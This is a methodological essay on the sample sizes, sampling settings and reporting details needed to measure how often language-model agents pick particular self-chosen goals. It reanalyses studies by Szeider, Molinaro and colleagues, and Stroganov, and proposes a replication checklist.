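Messing projects that using three judges, each with three versions of the instructions, would halve the standard error at nine times the cost of judging each response once. Adding two more versions of the instructions and repeating every judgment eight times would reduce the standard error by only another 5% and raise the cost to 120 times that of judging each response once. Messing advises starting with a small pilot in which several judges rate the same items. For a recurrence experiment, it would also make sense to hide the temperature and the prompt from the judge so that they can't influence the label.

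Simple scoring rules can be wrong too. In one of the brand studies behind *The Dice Roll Method*, a program searched answers for company names without checking that each match was a whole word. It found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, and a corrected version found it in 437.

Errors of this kind matter most for rare objectives. Suppose an objective has a true rate of 1%, and the judge detects it 90% of the time but also reports it in 2% of the transcripts that lack it. The measured rate would be 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported cases would be false. If the true rate were 60%, the same judge would give a measured rate of 55%. For a rare objective, people should therefore read every transcript that the judge assigns to it, rather than only a small random sample.

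### How many runs a rare objective needs

Setting (1 − q)^n, the chance of missing an objective with rate q in n independent runs, to 5% gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

| True recurrence rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The table also gives an upper limit on the rate of an objective that never appears. If an objective never appears in 299 runs, the researcher can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1%. If it never appears in 100 runs, the limit is about 3%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. These figures apply to one prompt at one group of settings.

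Common objectives take fewer runs to detect than rare ones, but measuring their rates precisely still takes many. For a rate of 60%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points requires about 1,000 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45% between two conditions, a researcher needs about 170 runs in each. Five runs per condition, a common number in the studies that Żatuchin reviewed, is far too few. In his simulations with five runs per condition, even a large difference was detected less than a fifth of the time.

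If the judge was right, one appearance of a rare objective in 299 runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.01% to 1.9%.

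## Three studies of self-chosen goals and their sampling settings

Experiments on self-chosen goals usually have far fewer runs per condition than these figures require. Szeider ran each model three times. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, ran each model three times under each of three instructions. Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 50 times across ten versions of a game. All three report that models behave in characteristic ways, but their sampling settings differ, so the same consistency is stronger evidence in some studies than in others.

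### Szeider: three runs of each model with no task

Each of Szeider's agents ran for ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the software restarted it with its full history. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator. Its prompt described it as a task-free agent "designed for continuous exploration" that could do what it wanted. Each agent's ten cycles share a context, so the study has 18 instances.

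Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In the first, agents set themselves a project. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm inspired by ants and wrote code to test it. In the second, agents ran experiments on themselves. One Gemini agent tried to predict its next action and got it wrong. In the third, agents philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Listed temperature | Listed top-p | Pattern in the three runs | Messages to the operator per run |
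|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | Project, 3 times | 2.3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | None | Project, 3 times | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | Philosophy, 3 times | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0.95 | Self-experiment twice, philosophy once | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0.95 | Philosophy twice, self-experiment once | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | 0.95 | Each pattern once | 2.0 |

Szeider describes some models as "deterministically adopting a single pattern across all runs". Three runs are too few to support that claim. A model that adopts a pattern in only 29% of runs would still show it in all three about 2.5% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 29% to 100%.

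A low temperature weakens the evidence further. In the one-token version of the running example, an agent that chooses objective A with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 has a 22% chance of choosing it three times out of three. An agent that chooses A with probability 0.99 has a 97% chance, so the result favours the stronger preference by about 4.5 to 1. At temperature 0.2, the first agent's chance rises to 91%, and the result barely distinguishes the two agents.

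These figures assume that one token decides the objective, which is unlikely for agents that write tens of thousands of characters. The Sonnet and Gemini runs also split two to one despite listed temperatures of 0.2 and 0.15. Still, Opus's three matching runs are weak evidence of what it would do at temperature 1.

The GPT-5 runs may be better evidence than their listed temperature of 0.0 suggests. OpenAI fixes GPT-5's temperature at 1, and the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reproduces the error a developer got after requesting 0.1 from a GPT-5 model. Szeider's runs finished anyway, so some software probably dropped the 0.0 setting before it reached the model. A reply in the thread puts o3 in the same group of reasoning models, so o3's listed 0.1 may also have had no effect. If both models ran at temperature 1, their six matching runs are stronger evidence of a disposition than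 Opus's three.

The study gives stronger evidence that the models differ from one another. If the 18 pattern labels were shuffled at random among the runs, three or more of the six models would get the same label on all their runs only about 1% of the time. However, the models' listed temperature, top-p and output limit also differed, and these settings may have caused some of the difference. Szeider also defined the three patterns from the same 18 runs, which makes it easier to find categories that fit the models.

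The patterns are also broad. One GPT-5 agent refined a design over several versions and another built a system for managing personal knowledge, and both count as projects. Counting specific projects would have shown much less agreement in the same transcripts.

### The operator's replies

The operator gave only brief replies to agents that wrote first, but some replies affected what happened next. When an Opus agent drew a connection to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the operator challenged it, and the agent turned to scientific theories of consciousness. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent made finitude its main theme. The operator also told a Gemini agent that the experiment was meant to see what an agent with freedom would investigate, and approved the agent's definition of emergence.

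Opus, Sonnet and Gemini sent the operator the most messages, and they studied themselves in all nine of their runs. Agents that study themselves may have more questions for the operator. The replies may also have encouraged them to continue. The study can't separate these explanations because every agent had access to the operator. The runs were also not fully isolated, since an operator who has read one transcript may answer the next agent differently.

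### Why Grok varied at a listed temperature of zero

OpenRouter's *Parameters* states that a model at temperature 0 always gives the same response to a given input. Szeider used OpenRouter to reach all six models, and Grok, listed at 0.0, followed a different pattern in each run. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The setting may not have taken effect. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, requests can by default go to a provider that does not support all of their parameters. The AI company Nous Research advises users of its agent software that a stricter option avoids silently dropped parameters. Without a working temperature setting, Grok would have run at its default.
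- Rounding may have swapped near-ties. Grok's responses averaged about 45,000 characters per run, or perhaps 11,000 tokens. If near-ties were as common as in Patodiya's tests, each run would have contained about 65 of them.
- Different providers may have handled different requests. OpenRouter now chooses at random among suitable providers when a model has several, though its rules may have been different in 2025.
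- The operator may have answered the three agents differently.

The published results don't show which of these happened, but complete logs could narrow down the possibilities. If two runs differed before the first message to the operator, the operator did not start the divergence. If they split within the first few tokens, that would suggest ordinary sampling, while a split after a hundred or more would fit rounding better. The comparison would have to include Grok's reasoning, since the runs could differ there first.

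Grok's variation also casts doubt on the temperatures listed for the other models. If a temperature of 0.0 did not apply to Grok, there is less reason to trust the 0.2 listed for Opus.

### Molinaro and colleagues: fifty runs over ten configurations

Molinaro and colleagues gave their models a narrower choice. In their game, the player is an apprentice alchemist who picks one of six potions to brew and then guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. After 12 practice trials, the player chooses freely for 144 trials, with no reward for learning any recipe, and then takes a surprise test. Each prompt contained the results of all earlier trials, so one game counts as one instance, however many choices it contains.

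The main experiment used temperature 1. The researchers then repeated it at temperature 0 with the four models that allowed that setting. They also repeated it at temperature 1 with three models told to reason step by step. The table shows how often a model chose the same potion as in the previous trial. The 175 human players did so 54% of the time.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 with reasoning |
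|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | Not available | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 97% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 97% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 61% | 30% |
| Centaur | 35% | 99% | Not tested |

Molinaro and colleagues report that most findings held at temperature 0. Claude and Qwen hardly changed, as expected if they already gave most of the probability to the same potion.

Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human psychology experiments, is an exception. At temperature 1 it repeated itself less than people did, and at temperature 0 it almost never changed potion. Testing it only at temperature 0 would have led to the opposite conclusion about how it differs from people. The temperature 1 result has a weakness too, because Centaur often gave invalid answers at that setting and the researchers had to retry the same prompt until it gave a valid one.

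Reasoning changed the results for Qwen and Gemini more than temperature did. Qwen's repeat rate fell by 25 percentage points with reasoning but rose by only 3 at temperature 0. An experimenter who varies only the temperature could therefore miss the larger effect of reasoning.

The low variability between instances is clearest for Claude. In all 50 games at temperature 1, it chose the first potion on the list most often, and it did the same at temperature 0. This looks more like a habit of picking the first option than a preference for a particular potion.

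### What the ten configurations add

Each model played about five games in each of ten configurations, which shuffled the potions' recipes, colours and positions. Claude chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between games was 47 percentage points, so in most games it chose them either nearly always or almost never. Claude's habit of choosing the potion at the top of the list would produce this pattern if about six of the ten configurations had a two-ingredient potion there. A team that ran 50 games of one configuration could have wrongly reported that Claude always seeks easy goals, or always avoids them.

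Repeats of a configuration are correlated, so the effective number of runs is between 10 and 50, depending on the intraclass correlation. For Claude's choice of easy or hard potions, the effective number must be close to 10, because the layout nearly determines the result.

The distinction also affects how far the first-potion result generalises. Treating the 50 games as independent gives a 95% interval of 93% to 100% for how often Claude favours that potion. For a claim about new layouts, it is safer to treat only the ten configurations as independent, which gives 69% to 100%.

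Molinaro and colleagues attribute all remaining variation at temperature 0 to the configurations. Rounding could also contribute, though probably not much with answers this short. The appendix's significance tests use a sample size of 50 games per model, but if the five reruns of each configuration were identical, the sample size should be ten. For example, at temperature 0, Gemini chose easy potions less often than people did (48% against 61%). The p-value for this difference is about 0.003 with 50 games, but would be about 0.15 with ten.

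The researchers also varied the game's content. When they replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words, Claude still favoured the first option in every game. When they used acrobatic moves instead, it did so in most games. In a fishing game that shuffled the order of the options on every trial, Claude abandoned its first goal in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each, so a habit of picking the first option cannot fully explain its persistence.

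### Stroganov: fifty-four experiments in self-modification

Stroganov let models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model could draft a new version, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and adopt or reject it. It could also declare that no further change was worthwhile, which Stroganov calls convergence. The usual limit was 20 adopted versions.

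One instruction gave no goal, another told the model to make itself happier, and a third told it to make itself better. Each of six models ran three times under each instruction, for 54 runs in total. All runs used the models' default temperature of 1.0, so a low temperature cannot have produced the agreement between runs.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total converged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
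| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 66–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 66–100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 30–93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 14–79% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 3–60% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 0.3–48% |

The intervals treat each model's nine runs as independent draws from an equal mix of the three instructions. They support a difference between the Claude models and both GPT-4o and Gemini, but the two models in the middle could rank almost anywhere.

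Stroganov mainly claims that convergence depends more on the model than on the instruction, and the counts largely support this. The model accounts for about half of the variation in the 54 outcomes, the instruction for 15%, the combination of the two for 21%, and differences between repeated runs for 15%. These shares are rough because each combination of model and instruction was run only three times.

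However, the difference comes almost entirely from the two instructions that set a goal. Under those, the Claude models converged in all 12 of their runs and the other four models in 4 of 24. With no goal, 15 of the 18 runs converged. The three exceptions were two GPT-4o runs and one Gemini run. If the exceptions were spread across runs at random, at least two would come from the same model about a third of the time. The no-goal condition, which is the closest to "do what you want", therefore provides little evidence that models differ in whether they stop. They may still differ in how soon they stop, since Opus needed one to three versions and Grok six to ten.

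The limits on run length also affect the counts. One Grok run under the "happier" instruction converged only at version 20, so it would have counted as a failure under a slightly lower limit. Grok's three "better" runs ended at version 18 or 19 because they reached the context length limit. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions and it still didn't converge, so that run's failure to stop is less likely to be an artefact of the run-length limit.

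Each instruction had only one wording, so a difference between the "happier" and "better" runs could come from the phrasing or the goal. Stroganov calls the study exploratory and lists the three runs per condition and the fixed temperature among its limitations.

### The shared core of values

Stroganov also reports that clarity, curiosity and honesty recur in all six models. A value belongs to this shared core if it appears in the final prompts of at least five of each model's nine runs. That is a low threshold for calling a value universal, because five of nine is compatible with a true rate from 21% to 86%. Helpfulness missed the core because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs, so one more appearance could have changed the list.

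The list also depends on how the prompts were coded. A language model broke each prompt into separate statements and labelled their themes, and keyword rules then sorted the themes into 21 groups. GPT-4o rarely uses the word "honest", so the rules count its references to accuracy and transparency as honesty. This is reasonable, but a stricter rule might have removed honesty from the core.

Counting by run was a good choice, since GPT-4o's longest run alone produced over 100 similar prompts.

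The values were already present in the first prompt that each model adopted, so repeated self-modification did not create them. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without letting them edit anything. In a simpler keyword analysis, their answers typically mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 groups of value words. Models trained as assistants seem to describe themselves in similar terms whenever someone asks, and the shared core may be a stock self-description rather than a set of goals.

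The models mistakenly trusted a single run in their own tests. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations from the "better" runs and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. A judge also blindly compared answers from before and after each of 20 revisions by GPT-4o, and its preference depended on the order of the answers every time.

### Which findings would survive a change of settings

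Findings that appeared at temperature 1 or at more than one setting are the most likely to hold at other temperatures. Findings that come from a few runs at a low temperature or depend on a cut-off are less certain.

| Finding | Likely to survive? | Cheap extra test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects (Szeider) | Probably, if they ran at temperature 1 | 30 one-cycle runs of each |
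| Opus 4.1 turns to philosophy (Szeider) | Unclear | 30 one-cycle runs at temperature 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours the first potion (Molinaro and colleagues) | Very likely | Shuffle the list on every trial |
| Centaur often changes potion (Molinaro and colleagues) | No, it reverses at temperature 0 | Ten games at temperature 0.5 |
| Claude models stop revising and GPT-4o does not when told to improve (Stroganov) | Probably | New wordings of the instruction |
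| All six models share three values (Stroganov) | Broadly, but the exact list may change | 30 runs of each model up to the first adopted prompt |

Extending Szeider's experiment would take little compute because agents seem to settle on a broad direction almost at once. Thirty runs of one cycle should take no more compute than three runs of ten. If Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all 30 at temperature 1, the lower end of the confidence interval would rise from 29% to 88%. An automatic reply could replace the operator. A researcher should first check whether the first cycle of each existing run predicts that run's pattern. The first cycle may show whether an agent will pursue projects or study itself, but not whether its self-study will take the form of philosophy or experiments, since the Gemini agent designed its experiment only in the sixth or seventh cycle. A temperature sweep also needs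 a model that accepts a temperature setting, which rules out the newest Claude models.

Ten one-cycle runs of Grok at temperature 0, with a single provider and OpenRouter's stricter parameter option switched on, would help explain why the original runs varied. If the new runs were identical, the original variation probably came from the settings, the routing or the operator. If they still diverged, rounding would be a more plausible cause.

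Shuffling the potion list within a game would show whether Claude is following a particular potion or the first position in the list. If it follows the position, it will keep changing potions. If it keeps choosing the same potion, the list order may have influenced only its first choice. Molinaro and colleagues could also learn more about new layouts, without running more games, by playing 50 configurations once each instead of ten configurations five times each.

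Counting the values in Stroganov's study again over more runs would take few conversations, because the values appear in the first adopted prompt and each run could stop there. GPT-4o held about three test conversations per version, so 30 such runs would take about 85 conversations, fewer than two of its full 20-version runs took under the "no goal" instruction. A value with a true rate of 56% would then have a confidence interval of roughly 37% to 75%, which is too wide to show that it appears in most runs. Showing that would take about 300 runs, or fewer for a value that recurs more often.

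## What to report so that others can replicate a recurrence claim

To rerun Szeider's experiment with Grok, another team would need to know whether the listed temperature of 0.0 reached the model, which company served each request, and what the operator wrote. Gaps like these are common. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI models and came with code or data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to rerun, and none of those reruns fully reproduced the original results.

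### Three aims of a replication

A replication may aim at the same text, the same recurrence rate within error, or the same conclusion under other reasonable settings. Each aim needs different information:

| Aim | What the second team needs | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | The weights, seed, number format, serving software, hardware, cache state and every token of context | Generally impossible |
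| Same rate within error | The model version, prompt, tools, settings that took effect, number of runs, exclusions and judging rules | Possible while the provider still offers that version |
| Same conclusion under other settings | All of the above, plus a conclusion precise enough to fail and the range of settings it should survive | Possible for wording, reasoning effort and judge, but often not for temperature |

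Researchers don't agree on names for these aims. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) call a result replicable if the same data, code and model yield it again, reproducible if the same model yields similar findings on new data, and robust if it survives a change of model, version or prompt. They note that some disciplines swap "replicable" and "reproducible". A paper that calls its results reproducible should therefore specify which aim it means.

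Most teams cannot reproduce exactly the same text. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Randomness In Large Language Models* that exact reproduction is generally not possible through a commercial service.

Reproducing the same rate is a more realistic aim. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a replication succeeds if its estimates fall within margins fixed in advance, such as within two standard deviations of the original average. For a recurrence rate, the margin has to allow for chance in both experiments. Suppose the first team finds objective A in 60 of 100 instances, and a second team also runs 100. If the true rate is 60% in both, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A margin of two standard deviations is therefore about 14 points, so the replication succeeds if the second team finds objective A in 46 to 74 instances.

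Requiring the new rate to fall inside the original 95% interval of 50% to 70% would be too strict, because two experiments of this size with the same true rate would fail that test about 17% of the time. With small experiments, the comparison is too lenient. With ten instances each, the margin is 44 points, so 2 out of 10 would count as agreement with 6 out of 10. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 190 instances in each experiment.

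Whether a conclusion holds at other settings depends on how the original team worded it. At temperature 0.2, the one-token version of the example agent chooses A 97% of the time, so "A is the most common objective" still holds but "A appears in 60% of instances" does not.

### Outputs as draws from a distribution

Coqueret and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a language model's outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. They say the same request can get different answers because of sampling, rounding, silent model updates and expert routing, in which a model sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts.

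Coqueret and colleagues examine how variation in a language model's labels affects regression results. In their example, the model classifies the sentiment of each corporate filing, and the labels go into a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another.

Suppose half of all filings are positive, and the shares of the companies that filed them rise 2 percentage points more than the rest. If the model mislabels a random 10% of filings, a tenth of the companies in each group belong in the other, and the measured difference shrinks to 1.6 points. A rerun mislabels a different set of filings and gives a slightly different estimate. Errors related to share prices could distort the result more, or even reverse it.

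The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In tests on three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of measurement could change the sign of a regression coefficient. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, report that statistical conclusions in finance and accounting tasks mostly held up even when the model's outputs were inconsistent. They judge that those tasks carry a relatively low risk of "G-hacking", their term for running a generative model several times and reporting only the favourable outcomes.

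Recurrence experiments are probably more vulnerable to G-hacking, because their outcome is itself a count across runs that vary. If a researcher runs the example agent in five batches of ten, at least one batch has a 60% chance of containing eight or more instances of A. Reporting only that batch would make the agent's 60% rate of A look like 80% or more. A paper should therefore state how many runs the team started, including pilots, and the rule for when to stop.

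### What existing guidance requires

Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages (the accompanying code and data), with advice for the data editors who check them. Other fields have published their own guidance.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the GUIDE-LLM checklist. The team started with 29 candidate items and consulted experts in two rounds, of 68 and 80 people. The 14 items that received more than two thirds of the final votes made the checklist. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) gives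 a minimum to report at each of six stages of a study.

| Information | GUIDE-LLM | Baltes and colleagues | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | Included | Must | Minimum |
| Sampling settings | Included where applicable | Must if the researcher set them, should if left at default | Minimum |
| Exact prompts | Included | Must | Minimum |
| Transcripts or raw outputs | Optional | Should | Minimum |

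The largest disagreement is over transcripts. GUIDE-LLM covers many kinds of study, including some in which the model only helps to write materials, so it makes sense that it leaves transcripts optional. Lin's stricter rule fits a recurrence claim better, because the claim depends on how someone sorted the transcripts by objective, and nobody can check the sorting without them.

Lin also asks for the unit of analysis, the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, none of which is among GUIDE-LLM's 14 items. A researcher could complete that checklist and still present 200 runs of one prompt as evidence about prompts in general.

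Baltes and colleagues give the most detail on agents. They say researchers must summarise which tools the model could use and should publish the full tool descriptions, because the wording and order of the descriptions can affect which tool the model picks. Researchers should also record what the model wrote, which tools it called and what those tools returned, so that readers can tell whether a result came from the model or its environment.

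### The items and the errors they prevent

The following list combines this guidance with the needs of a recurrence experiment:

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the dates of all runs | Comparing two different models that share a name |
| Provider and route, including any company that passes requests on | Attributing a difference between services to the model |
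| Temperature, truncation rules and their order, and whether the provider applied them | Mistaking the effect of a low temperature for a strong preference |
| Reasoning effort, and whether reasoning was on | Comparing agents that deliberated for different lengths of time |
| Seeds, or the fact that none were available | Counting copies of one run as separate runs |
| For local runs: number format, engine version, hardware, batch invariance and cache state | Failing to replay a run without knowing why |
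| Full prompt, system instructions, tools, files and time limits | Giving the second team's agent a different task |
| Runs started, failed and excluded, with reasons | Raising a rate by dropping runs that tend to choose something else |
| The unit counted as independent, and the number of units | Reporting an interval that is too narrow for the claim |
| The judge's version, settings and instructions, and any human check | Mistaking a stricter judge for a change in behaviour |
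| Raw outputs with the label given to each | Preventing others from recounting with a different definition |

A model's name may not be enough to identify the version. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names ending in "latest". By contrast, Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed name even though it contains no date. OpenAI returns a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration behind each response. Baltes and colleagues point out that researchers can use the fingerprint to detect a change in configuration, but not to restore the earlier one. For a local model, a checksum of the weights file lets another team confirm that it has the same file.

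Some services can switch models partway through an experiment. For example, Claude Opus 5 refuses some requests for safety reasons, and developers can choose to have another model answer those requests automatically. If that option is on, a sample of 100 instances might include several responses from a different model, so the log should record which model produced each response.

Papers should also report their reasoning settings, because defaults differ between models. A request that does not mention thinking runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 also leaves its thinking text out of the response by default, and developers who ask for it get a summary. A team that publishes its "raw outputs" should say whether they include the reasoning, a summary of it or neither. The same effort label can also mean different numbers of tokens on different models, since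 Anthropic changed the amount behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

### Settings that a researcher cannot choose or see

The methods section should list only settings that took effect. If the provider fixes the temperature, the paper should report it as "provider default, not adjustable". It should never list a value that the team sent but the service ignored, because readers will assume the model used it.

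| Situation | What to write |
|---|---|
| The provider fixes the setting, or ignores any value sent | "Provider default, not adjustable" |
| The researcher could have changed it but did not | "Not set; the documented default on 3 November 2026 was 1" |
| The service accepted a value, but nothing confirms that it took effect | "0.2 requested; effect not confirmed" |
| The provider does not disclose it | "Not disclosed" |

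The GUIDE-LLM instructions suggest writing "N/A" for items that do not apply, with a brief explanation if useful. For sampling settings the explanation is essential, because "Temperature: N/A" could mean that the model has no such setting, that the provider hides it, or that the researcher did not check it.

Some recent papers report these details well. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compares situation reports written by language models with human ones, lists the settings separately for each role a model played, including the judges. It states that "Temperature was omitted (provider default)" and that the software never sends a top-p value. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a temperature of 0.7 for most models and 1.0 for gpt-5-mini, the lowest value OpenAI then supported for it. It also gives the collection dates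 and warns that providers may have updated their services in between.

Reporting one temperature rule for all models can hide an exception. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) set each model to 10% of its maximum temperature, but discloses that DeepSeek R1's online service ignored the setting. Without that disclosure, readers would have assumed that R1 also ran at a low temperature.

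Whether a setting works can also depend on the route and the date. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its two ways of setting the reasoning effort for Claude 4.6 and newer models. A request for low effort made that way would have got the default in May but low effort in July. Two teams with identical code could therefore get different rates, and only the route and dates would explain why.

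### From a vague sentence to a methods paragraph

Nobody can replicate the claim "The model consistently chose objective A," because it could describe three matching runs at temperature 1, 97 of 100 runs at temperature 0.2, or 100 greedy reruns. The example agent could produce all three results.

A complete paragraph might read as follows (the model names and results are invented):

> Each instance of Example-32B (weights revision 4f1c, BF16) started with an empty memory, the prompt in Appendix A, three tools and a fresh copy of the same twelve files. The model ran from 3 to 5 November 2026 on one H100 GPU under ExampleServe 2.3, with batch-invariant kernels on and prefix and response caching off. The temperature was 1, with no truncation. The model has no reasoning mode. Every instance had its own seed, listed in the archive. Four of the 104 instances crashed before choosing an objective,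 which left 100. Example-Judge 2 (temperature 0, instructions in Appendix B) labelled the transcripts, and two people who read 50 of them agreed with 49 of its labels. Objective A appeared in 60 of the 100 instances (95% interval 50% to 70%), B in 30 and C in 10. This interval treats instances as independent and applies only to this prompt. In further sets of 100 instances, A appeared in 78% at temperature 0.5 (69% to 86%) and 52% at temperature 1.5 (42% to 62%). Across ten wordings of the prompt, with 20 instances of each at temperature 1, A appeared in 58% (47% to 69%, treating wordings as the independent units; intraclass correlation 0.05). The archive contains all transcripts, labels and code, including those of the crashed instances.

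A reader can calculate from this paragraph alone that the rate would be 62% if all four crashed instances had chosen A and 58% if none had, so the exclusions hardly matter. The reader can also see that A stays the most common objective across the temperature sweep, but that its rate depends on the setting. The interval for the ten wordings is slightly wider than the one for the single prompt, despite twice as many runs, because it supports a broader claim.

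With a closed model, the details of the hardware and settings would have to change:

> Requests went directly to the provider, which returned the same model name for every response. Temperature, top-p and top-k were at the provider's defaults and could not be adjusted. No seed setting was available. Reasoning effort was explicitly set to high, and automatic switching to other models was off. The provider did not disclose the number format, hardware or cache state.

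This team could not run a temperature sweep, but it could still vary the effort level, the wording and the day.

### Costly logs, sensitive logs and withdrawn models

Software can record most of the items above automatically while the experiment runs, and they are much harder to reconstruct afterwards. Automatic recording also helps answer the objection that reporting them all is too much work. Feuerriegel and colleagues take this objection seriously, since experts on their panel repeatedly asked for a short checklist, and long ones can encourage people to tick boxes without thinking.

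Storage is rarely a problem if the log avoids repetition. An agent resends its transcript at every step, so a log of full requests would hold about 5 million tokens for a run of 100 steps that adds 1,000 tokens per step. Saving only what each step added takes 100,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes of English text, so 100 such runs would fit in about 40 megabytes.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because an agent with access to real email or customer records may copy them into its transcript. Baltes and colleagues recommend replacing names and confidential material with placeholders and marking the changes, or publishing summaries and representative examples if even that reveals too much. The log for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* contains no text, only the length, token count and cost of each call and a hash of each request. A hash is a short code computed from a text that changes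 if the text does. Publishing hashes of the transcripts would let an auditor with private access to the transcripts confirm that nobody had altered them, but other readers still could not check whether an instance chose objective A.

The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to explain why any data are not public. Authors should also tell the association's data editor whether they can supply a private copy. An offer to share data "upon request" is generally not acceptable if the authors decide who gets access. Journals could apply the same rules to transcripts that cannot be made public. Researchers who study self-chosen goals can mostly avoid this problem by giving the agent invented files.

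Once a provider retires a version of a closed model, nobody can measure its recurrence rate again, however good the original report was. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore prefer open-weight models, which researchers can save and rerun. They also discuss an earlier experiment in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. The language models varied more between rounds than human coders did, except for a locally installed Llama model, which varied less.

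Saving an open-weight model also takes some planning. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, written from an economics data editor's perspective, raises doubts about long-term preservation on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Research archives often limit file sizes, so they may not accept the weights.

Some questions about self-chosen goals have to be studied on closed models, because the most capable models are closed. Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model as a baseline. In a recurrence experiment, the baseline lets later teams check that they have rebuilt the prompt, tools and judging correctly, though it doesn't directly measure the closed model's rate. If they reproduce the open model's original rate, a different rate for a newer closed model is less likely to come from a mistake in their setup.

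The conference checklist that Orly and colleagues completed for their paper lets authors support reproducibility with detailed instructions or access to a hosted model, and states that reproducibility may be "tricky in some cases". If the model is no longer available, another team can still apply the instructions to its successor, but that would test a new model instead of replicating the old result.

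A team with little time or space could report this minimum:

- the exact model name, provider, route and dates
- the temperature, truncation and reasoning effort that took effect, or "provider default, not adjustable"
- the full prompt and list of tools
- the number of runs started, failed and excluded
- the count for each objective, with an interval and the unit it treats as independent
- the judge's version and instructions
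- the transcripts and their labels, or a stated reason for withholding them

The transcripts deserve priority if a closed model is likely to become unavailable, because a team cannot generate new ones once the model no longer runs. A team can often work out a missing default or date from old documentation.
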